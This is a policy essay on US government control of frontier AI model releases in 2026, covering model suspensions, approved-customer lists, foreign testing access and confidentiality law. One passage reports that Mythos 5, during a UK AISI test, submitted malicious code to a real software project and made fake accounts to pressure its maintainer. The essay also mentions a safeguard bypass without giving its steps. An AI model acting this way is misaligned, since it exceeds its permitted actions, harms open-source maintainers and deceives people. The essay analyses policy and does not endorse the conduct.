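On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few cyberdefence partners. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order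 unprecedented.

The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but had received only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

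Anthropic had a lot to lose and chose what to publish, but at least one outside expert agrees with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. The government doesn't appear to have published its own evidence.

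Anthropic had given the US government early access. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The directive is therefore poor evidence that the government punishes companies for staying out of testing. Other developers may have drawn the more worrying lesson that cooperating had not protected Anthropic.

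The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards. Officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 19 days offline.

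By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after the company also agreed to a broader set of security commitments. According to DW, one condition in Lutnick's letter was that Anthropic would proactively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic's own list includes wider early access for government testers, company staff to work alongside them, computing power for government testing and research, and dedicated teams for "shared government priorities". Anthropic says some of this continues earlier work and presents the rest as its own proposals, but it is hard to know how freely it made them while its main product was offline.

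### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick, the company announced that only a small group would get the model for now, a limit it had accepted at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company also judged that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

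O'Brien reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers. OpenAI used softer wording, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A company can still choose its own customers if it only sends officials a list, but not if it must wait for their approval. The public record doesn't show which happened.

It also does not show why OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is a guess about motive, though the timing makes it plausible. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

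Some of Trump's allies thought this had gone too far. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the administration would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The government then seems to have extended its control to future models. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House was dictating which companies and organisations could get the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. Future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner, according to one person cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

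A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, telling CNBC that companies took part in testing by choice and alone decided when and how widely to release a model. That may fairly describe OpenAI's legal position, since it agreed to a request, but it doesn't describe Anthropic's in June, when a legal order kept two of its models from foreign users. Critics on both the left and the right have called the result de facto licensing, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes.

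The August framework was supposed to identify the trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But after the White House briefed companies on it, Mitchell reported that it was still unclear who would qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", even though outsiders didn't understand the programme. In October, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had seen it. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not from independent critics.

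In December VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models resembled a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models, give the reasons, or say whether a developer could have released a rejected model anyway. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might be among the "several", although the passage is about unreleased models. VandeHei thought the government's approach was smart, and he may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some worse reason.

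### Thirty days or the risk of ninety

Suppose a developer expects the government's review to delay its launch by the full 30 days. It also thinks that if it refuses the review, the government will suspend its model for 90 days (a figure invented for this example) with probability *p*. Refusing would lose the developer 90 × *p* days on average, which is more than the 30 days lost by joining if *p* is above one in three. The average loss from refusing is 18 days at a risk of 20% and 45 days at 50%, so the developer should refuse in the first case and join in the second.

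This result depends heavily on the length of the suspension. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If every suspension were that short, a developer would lose fewer days by refusing than by joining and accepting a 30-day review, even if a suspension were certain. Counting only lost days, Anthropic's case gives other developers no reason to accept the review.

But a day of suspension probably costs more than a day of delay, because it takes a product away from customers who already rely on it. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, at a valuation of more than $900 billion (Insurance Journal, 2026). If a day of suspension costs twice as much as a day of delay, joining becomes cheaper once the chance of suspension exceeds one in six, instead of one in three. The review may also delay a release by less than 30 days. Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because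 he thought developers could now comply without delaying releases, presumably by preparing the launch while the government tests. This will be harder if officials insist on nearly finished models.

The sum also holds only if joining removes the risk of suspension, which it didn't for Anthropic. If joining only cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, a developer that joins loses 30 + 22.5 = 52.5 days on average, compared with 45 for one that refuses. A developer would need to know how much protection it gets in return for its 30 days, and there is no guarantee of any in the order.

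A developer's choice also depends on what its rivals do. If every leading developer joins, all are delayed by the same month, and a company that refuses gains a month's lead but becomes an obvious target for punishment. If none joins, the government would have to punish the whole industry. The first few big companies to decide could therefore determine what the others do.

The sum also leaves out the secrets a developer risks during testing, the flaws that testers may catch before launch, and the contracts it may gain or lose. The developer also has to guess *p*, and it can't estimate its risk well when the policy reverses within weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. A cautious company may join only because it can't rule out a worse outcome if it refuses.

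### Favouritism among companies

An organisation that gets a powerful model early can repair its own systems first and start building on the model before its competitors do. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was choosing recipients company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

There is decent evidence that large developers know more about the rules than small ones. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out could have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. But a White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft.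 The imbalance could also be fairly innocent, since few companies make models that would qualify and officials would naturally talk to those first.

No public evidence shows that officials have put a political ally on the trusted-partner list or kept an opponent off it. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, has described hypothetical cases in which the Republican National Committee gets a model before an election while the Democratic one doesn't, or the president holds up a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. Outsiders can't rule such cases out, because nobody has published the trusted-partner list and OpenAI did not name the approved customers when it restricted GPT-5.6 Sol.

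Developers also favour some companies over others, and CNBC notes that they often gave early access to major business customers. A company that one developer passes over can try another, but if the government controls access to every leading model, a company that it passes over has no alternative.

### Political bargaining

The case that the June directive was political rests mostly on its context. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The day after the directive, Sacks accused the company of releasing Fable 5 recklessly. The Philadelphia Inquirer assumed a political motive in its headline, *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

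However, Amazon's researchers did find a way past the safeguards, even if officials overreacted. OpenAI, which had a less contentious relationship with the administration, also faced restrictions two weeks later. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Officials probably acted because they were alarmed and already distrusted the model's developer.

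A suspension gives officials something to trade, even if it starts for good reasons. In the same month, Trump floated the idea of the government owning stakes in leading AI companies. None of the reporting links that idea to a model's release. But a company that is losing customers every day is in a weak position to refuse an unrelated request, and the public may see only the final announcement.

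### Capture in both directions

Government testers could become too dependent on the companies they test. Anthropic is offering them staff, computing power and testing tools. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

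The scale is sensible. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. But if the government adopts the scale, the companies under review will have written the criteria for when it should step in. Officials need enough expertise and computing power of their own to disagree with those criteria.

So far there is evidence of an opportunity for capture, but not of a biased finding. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". That agreement doesn't show whether CAISI is captured, because an honest tester would also agree if the safeguards were strong. CAISI could help outsiders judge by publishing its results itself.

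RUSI worries more about the state capturing the companies. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone and officials can press hardest on whichever is weakest at the time. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a risk has little room to refuse. RUSI thinks a common standard would make it politically easier for developers to resist. Anthropic's teams for "shared government priorities" show how talks about a single model can lead to a much wider relationship. But OpenAI publicly criticised the process while complying with it, which a fully captured company would have been unlikely to do.

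### Does a reviewer need leverage?

Supporters of strong reviews can reply that a reviewer without leverage is of little use. If testers discover that a model can shut down a power grid but they can't stop its release, the developer can launch it anyway. UK AISI couldn't even require access to Mythos 5.1 before launch.

This is a good argument for some power to stop a release, and several critics of the June directive accept it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily.

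The power they support is much narrower than the pressure the administration can apply now. To stop a dangerous release, an official needs to be able to delay a particular model because of a particular danger. The official may also need to limit a risky model to organisations that can use it safely, but a general rule could define which organisations qualify, so the White House would not need to pick them one by one. Threatening a developer's other government contracts does not make its model safer.

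Leverage can also make problems harder to find. Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and within days the government had restricted a model from a company that Amazon backs. The next team to find such a flaw may hesitate to write it down. Developers may also show testers less if a bad result can take a product off the market. These risks are speculative, but they are a reason for officials to use the power rarely and explain each use.

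On the available evidence, the June directive was a poor use of leverage, because it took a model offline over something that weaker models could also do. The secret rejections that VandeHei reported may have been better decisions. If the NSA held back a model that would have shown hostile states how to break common encryption, it did the public a great service.

### Legitimate conditions and abuse

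A fair system would need published criteria. The NSA has a good reason to hide its exact test questions, since developers could train their models to do badly on them, but it could still publish what triggers a suspension, including whether the model must be more dangerous than models already available to the public. Such a requirement alone might have kept Fable 5 online. RUSI suggests that governments and developers agree on minimum disclosures now and leave formal standards for later, because standards bodies work slowly.

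A developer should also get written reasons detailed enough for it to fix the problem. If the reasons are classified, staff with security clearances can read them. In June, Anthropic had to infer the government's reasons from a report it believed was the basis for the directive.

Appeals are harder to arrange, because the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Lutnick's letter echoed the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Judges already examine classified evidence in closed hearings, so secrecy doesn't make an appeal impossible. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee court review whichever power a president uses. The court would have to rule within days, since a frontier model can lose its lead in a few months.

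Time limits would help even without a court. Congress could make every suspension lapse after 14 days unless a named official renewed it with new written reasons. Under that rule, an official would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The 30-day review period also needs a justification. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The White House cut the period from 90 days, which suggests that it was negotiable.

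An official who follows all these rules could still attach an unreasonable condition to a release. One way to judge a condition is to ask whether it makes the model safer. Anthropic's new classifier passes this test, and computing power for testing Fable 5 probably does too. Demands for shares in the company or staff for unrelated government projects would fail it.

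## How early access becomes leverage over other countries

Foreign governments have even less protection than American developers, which can lobby in Washington, go to an American court or decline to hand over their next model. A foreign government that wants early access to an American model can only ask the company, which may not be free to grant it.

### What seeing a model first is worth

If a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, a government that gets it a month before others can spend that month fixing the flaws in its own hospitals. The advantage is fairly small for common commercial products, because a maker's fix usually goes to customers everywhere. But hospitals also have custom software and badly configured networks, and a fix from abroad won't help with those.

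The first country to get access also learns what the others are about to face. It can warn all of them, some of them or none, and a government that has never used the model can't easily check what it is told. During the encryption episode, the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, while governments that weren't briefed had only public notices that didn't explain the weakness.

If the country that gets a model first can also decide when its allies get it, it can use that access to bargain with them. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) predicts that an inner circle of allies will have to accept American technical standards, security requirements and information-sharing arrangements, while other countries will find frontier models harder to get. A Chinese university is not a neutral judge of American policy, but the prediction is reasonable.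 It may even overestimate how well the inner circle will be treated, since the United States made Britain, a close ally, wait for access in September 2026.

### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first, apparently by its own choice. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. The Cabinet Office played the matter down, saying that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

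On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

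That last claim is hard to reconcile with earlier events. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, and Jones reports that it tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The Americans may have finished with both models before Britain got access. If not, the policy was newer than the official implied, or officials applied it loosely.

Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, according to Politico. Its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 had said that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is less clear whether OpenAI held anything back. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to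 Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes, and that the reversal covers Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story based on the same Telegraph report. Neither company nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters when it was published. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's reporting, and it isn't clear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

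There is no public evidence that Washington asked for anything in return. But a British minister had to lobby for access that the institute had enjoyed for three years, and nothing seems to stop the White House from making the same request again. Britain also wants stricter international rules for AI than Trump does, and plans to use frontier models to defend its government departments. Ministers who press for those rules may now worry that the next model will arrive late.

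### What a second tester adds

Suppose the first tester catches 70% of a model's serious flaws and the second catches 50% (invented figures). If they work independently, together they miss 15%, half of what the first would miss alone. If they use the same methods, the second may find almost nothing new. UK AISI and CAISI have worked together for years, so the benefit of having both test a model is probably somewhere between these two cases.

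A British tester also reports to a different government, which is useful when the American government has a political interest in a result. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, went further and argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. UK AISI has the resources to give a serious second opinion. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

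The institute's work on the Mythos 5 incident is the best recent example of what it can find. The example is awkward, though, because the public learned something important about a leading model only through the institute's failure to contain it. The model's unauthorised actions during the July 2026 test included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) published an incident report and then investigated why the model had behaved this way.

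Anthropic had released Mythos 5 the month before, so even late testing has some value. A late tester mostly loses the chance to change the model before anyone depends on it. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch, the American and British governments can each have the full 40 days if they test at the same time. If the Americans take the first 30 days, the British have ten. If the British need 20, either they stop halfway or the developer delays the launch.

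Testing at the same time would avoid this, and the official's stated reason doesn't rule it out, because American agencies can patch their systems while a few British researchers examine the same model. The reason is a much better argument for delaying a wide release, after which thousands of people could attack unpatched American systems. It justifies delaying UK AISI's access only if officials think the institute might leak the model or its findings.

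### Which countries got Mythos

Foreign governments had good reason to want Mythos. Jones writes that the model prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone would use it to attack the financial system. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (May 2026) reported that European governments wanted similar models for their own security testing.

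They got part of what they wanted for a while when Anthropic widened access on 2 June from roughly 50 organisations to about 150, in more than 15 countries. RUSI saw this as an attempt to make amends with European organisations, and noted that on the same day Trump signed the order giving Washington priority. Anthropic has not named most of the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many were European or how many were government bodies, though most countries had no recipient.

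Ten days later, the June directive against access by foreign nationals cut off Anthropic's newer models. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian that month, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive and the meeting settled nothing. The United States lifted the controls at the end of June, but in September Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations.

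CNBC reported in July that the US government must approve each partner on the developers' early-access lists. If that is right, foreign companies also depend on the US government for early access. A German bank that wants early access to a model would have to satisfy American officials as well as the developer, and its own government would have no part in the decision.

### National models and Chinese ones

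RUSI expects the American restrictions to strengthen the case for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies. It mentions a European Commission package that includes support for home-grown AI tools and computing infrastructure. It also mentions a British group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK and plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

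These plans are weak evidence that American priority is driving countries to build their own models. Governments don't put together a package of that size in a few weeks, and several of the national and regional models that RUSI lists, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, came before the executive order. The June cut-off probably did more to help supporters argue for existing projects than to start new ones. A national model would also be only a partial solution. Washington couldn't switch it off, but if it were a year behind the frontier, it couldn't show what next month's American model could do to the country's power grid.

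The evidence is stronger for a shift to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, Singapore's national programme builds on it, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. But much of this shift also predates privileged early access. Singapore turned to Qwen in 2025, and customers like open models because they are cheap, private and easy to adapt.

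Countries can now do more with a model whose weights are public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well as Mythos 5 in hacking tests on three new practice networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, so a government that Washington had refused access to Mythos 5 could have run a similar model on its own computers five months later. In July, AISI estimated that this lag in hacking ability was usually four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

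Open models limit American leverage, since a country that waits long enough will get the capability anyway. But criminals will get it at the same time, and they can remove an open model's safeguards. An ally wants early access so that it can repair its systems in the few months before attackers have the capability, and it loses that time if it waits for an open model.

Relying on Chinese models has its own risk. Beijing can't disable a model that a country has already downloaded, but it could discourage Chinese companies from publishing the next one.

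### If Washington may look first, who else may?

Companies that want to sell in a large market will often open their products to its government, and American companies have faced demands like this before. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments, including those of Russia and China, inspect Windows source code. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor working for a Russian defence agency review the code of ArcSight, a security product that the Pentagon used. The company wanted certification to sell the product to the Russian public sector. It said the review took place at its own research centre outside Russia and that no code left the premises.

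No public evidence shows that Beijing or Delhi has formally demanded an American model before release, but each could argue that it should have one. Several rules would justify Washington's access, and they have very different consequences:

- If a government may test what its own companies make, Washington sees American models and Beijing sees Chinese ones. Brussels and Delhi see few frontier models of any kind.
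- If a government may test what companies sell in its territory, Brussels and Delhi qualify easily. The EU already has legal powers of this sort. In March 2024 India told companies to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, though it dropped the requirement two weeks later.
- If allies may test each other's models, Britain qualifies and China doesn't, but someone has to decide who counts as an ally, and that can change with an election.
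- If a government may test whatever could be used to attack it, every government qualifies.

The second rule gives the clearest grounds for refusing Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no reason to submit to Chinese tests. Washington is also least likely to accept this rule, since it would let in dozens of governments.

China already has strict requirements for its own market. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies register chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with content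 that violates "core socialist values". The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

These rules are mainly about what a model tells the Chinese public, whereas the American order is about hacking. They don't guarantee Chinese agencies a period of use before anyone else. However, a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so the agencies could probably get an unreleased model by asking. The US government can't object very strongly if they do, because it has claimed first access to American models for its own intelligence agencies.

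### The home state's claim

The American official could have made a stronger argument than "because they're American companies". If a model developed in California escapes or helps someone attack a hospital, the United States has the police, courts and technical agencies to act against the developer. It can prosecute an American tester who leaks, but would struggle to prosecute a foreign one. Each additional tester also creates another way for a model or its secrets to get out. Giving 30 governments a version with reduced safeguards would be more dangerous than giving it to two.

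This is a strong argument against giving every country early access, but a weaker one against giving it to UK AISI. The institute can test a model through an interface that the developer controls, without holding the weights. Under the September policy, the US government would already have had the model before the institute got access. The developers may also be an easier target than the institute. Butcher cites Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, who told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The best point on the American side is that UK AISI lost control of a model in July, though contractors for American developers have made similar mistakes.

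Google DeepMind is a difficult case for any rule based on a developer's home country. Its parent company is American, but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. A British government that copied the September policy could ask it to withhold models from CAISI until British officials had finished with them.

Governments could limit the number of testers without letting the US government alone choose them. A few institutes could test each model at the same time, through the developer's interface, and share their findings with countries that have no tester. France or India would still have to trust someone else's results, but the results would come from more than one government, and any disagreement between the testers would be a useful warning.

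## Confidentiality terms that have been tried

A developer that lets a government test its models has to trust the testers with its secrets. The testers should keep those secrets from outsiders, such as rivals, reporters and hackers, and from parts of their own government that have no role in the testing. When the testing ends, they should return or destroy what they received.

An arrangement can meet one of these duties and fail the others. If a CAISI employee sends a report on an unreleased model to the NSA, the report stays within the government but reaches an agency that the developer may not have meant to inform. CAISI can then delete its own copy but not the NSA's.

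### The clause in Executive Order 14409

The White House order calls for "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" when a developer hands over a covered model, along with appropriate limits on use and disclosure. Insider risk is the danger from staff who already have access. The law firm Jenner & Block, in its client note *New AI Executive Order*, calls these protections critical for developers that want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public records requests.

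The clause is a reasonable start on keeping secrets from outsiders, but it does much less to keep them inside one agency. The recipient is the "Federal Government" as a whole, so an official could argue that passing a model to another department isn't disclosure. The government's access lasts up to 30 days, but the order doesn't specify whether any copies, test results and notes must then be returned or destroyed.

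The confidentiality clause also leaves a gap because it appears in the paragraph about access to covered models. A developer may have to reveal secrets before that stage, when it asks whether a model under development qualifies as covered, and again when it discusses which customers should become trusted partners. The order does not require confidentiality in either discussion.

The unpublished framework may fill these gaps. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies in September to get the text. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the terms of participation but not the classified benchmarks. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*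 reports that the office refused despite a September agreement with the group.

The framework itself is seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed rules on storage, staff vetting and deletion, so the important terms may be in separate contracts with each developer. Sources described high-security storage and access logs to Axios. Both would help keep a model from outsiders, and the logs could also show whether staff from an unexpected agency had opened it. The sources' account does not cover deletion.

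Section 5(c) stops a developer from using the order to sue the government, its staff or "any other person". If an NSA employee gives a model's test results to a friend at a rival company, the agency can dismiss the employee and prosecutors may be able to bring charges, but the developer can't sue the employee or the agency under the order. A careful developer would therefore want confidentiality terms in a signed contract before it hands anything over.

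Developers also owe confidentiality to other companies. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises them to consider whether their contracts with partners need new wording to allow government access. For example, a developer that has promised a hospital group never to share its data would need to check whether it can give the NSA a model trained on that data.

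### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

The texts of the American testing agreements don't appear to be public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said in May the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, can be a binding contract or a statement of good intentions, depending on its wording. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer could sue over a leak.

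Britain has published the memoranda that its technology department signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They are not legally binding and cover general cooperation, such as using AI in public services. They don't set out rules for handling an unreleased model. UK AISI's testing agreements with the companies don't appear to be public.

Most of what outsiders know about the testing therefore comes from the companies. NIST (2025) referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for the security improvements that resulted from joint American and British testing. The terms evidently allow developers to describe some of what testers found.

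Both institutes' record of keeping developers' secrets from outsiders looks good so far, since no leak from either has become public. Secrecy within government is weaker, because CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across government take part and UK AISI has staff from the intelligence agencies. A developer that agreed to this may find it acceptable, but the public doesn't know which agencies developers agreed to or what those agencies may keep. No retention or deletion rule from either institute's agreements appears to be public.

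Freedom-of-information law is unlikely to reveal much more. The British act covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department, but it exempts information supplied in confidence if the supplier could sue over its release. Another exemption protects commercial interests, though officials must weigh it against the public interest. Both exemptions are sensible for a model's design, but they are weaker reasons to withhold a standard deletion clause, from which a rival would learn nothing useful. Each institute could publish a blank template of its agreement and keep the technical details in a confidential annex.

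### What American law protects

Several American laws apply even if a testing agreement is vague. They mostly govern disclosure to the public, so they are better at protecting secrets from outsiders than at stopping one agency from sharing them with another.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the employee must lose their job. That is a light punishment for leaking something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The act does not cover most contractors. Prosecutors can charge a contractor under a separate law on trade-secret theft, with a maximum of ten years in prison, but they must prove that the contractor meant to benefit someone other than the owner.

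The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a company can't enforce the Trade Secrets Act itself, in a case where the carmaker Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing information about Chrysler's workforce. But the Court allowed companies to ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release their information. This helps a developer that learns of a planned release, and a 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify companies. Judicial review doesn't help if an employee leaks the information secretly.

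The act is also unclear about sharing between agencies. An agency that sends a model's test results to another for official work can argue that the law authorises the transfer. A developer that wants to limit such sharing would have to name the permitted agencies in its contract.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In a 2019 case about individual stores' food stamp revenue, the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Developers easily meet the first condition for weights and safeguard designs, and a written promise would satisfy the second.

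The words "obtained from" in Exemption 4 may leave the government's own test results unprotected. If CAISI tests a model and finds that it can hack into a bank, the government produced that finding, so the exemption may not cover it except where it reveals something the developer supplied. The government could classify the result instead, but then officials, not the developer, would decide whether to keep it secret.

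The lawsuit over the White House framework is testing this exemption. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. According to Bot Mutiny, the government invoked Exemption 4 because it had derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists submitted to it. A customer list is a typical commercial secret, but once officials decide who on it gets the model, the resulting partner list is partly a government decision, and it is harder to argue that the government merely "obtained" it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

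The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. The law is temporary and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Protect Democracy noted in September that Congress had since extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. Information shared while the law was in force stays protected, but a developer can't be sure that the law will protect what it shares about its next model.

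Cooperative research and development agreements offer firmer protection. Federal laboratories use these to work with companies, and NIST used them for a consortium on AI safety that it set up in 2024. The law behind them forbids the government from disclosing confidential commercial information that the company brings to the work, with no time limit. The agency may also keep new information that the work produces, such as test results, secret for up to five years. This is optional, so a company that wants to rely on it needs the agency to commit to it in the agreement. Five years is probably enough for the test results of a model that will be out of date in a year, but a general method of getting past safeguards could stay useful for longer.

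The statute has no penalties of its own and no requirement to return or destroy material. It applies only if the parties sign this type of agreement, and a memorandum of understanding doesn't automatically count. The public can't check which legal authority CAISI's current agreements use.

A developer might also get compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. The case concerned pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted while the law explicitly guaranteed secrecy. It had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep data from other years private. A vague testing agreement could therefore cost a developer a great deal of money. Even under a clear agreement, the developer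 would only get a payment years later and could never recover its weights.

The Federal Records Act forbids agencies from destroying federal records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. A model on loan may not count as a record, but the testers' reports and emails about it almost certainly do, so an agency that promises to destroy "everything" after 30 days may be promising something illegal. A better term would require the agency to delete the model and the developer's documents, list the records it must keep, and limit access to those records to people who need them.

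### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has put its confidentiality rules in public law. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The requirement covers the outside experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model.

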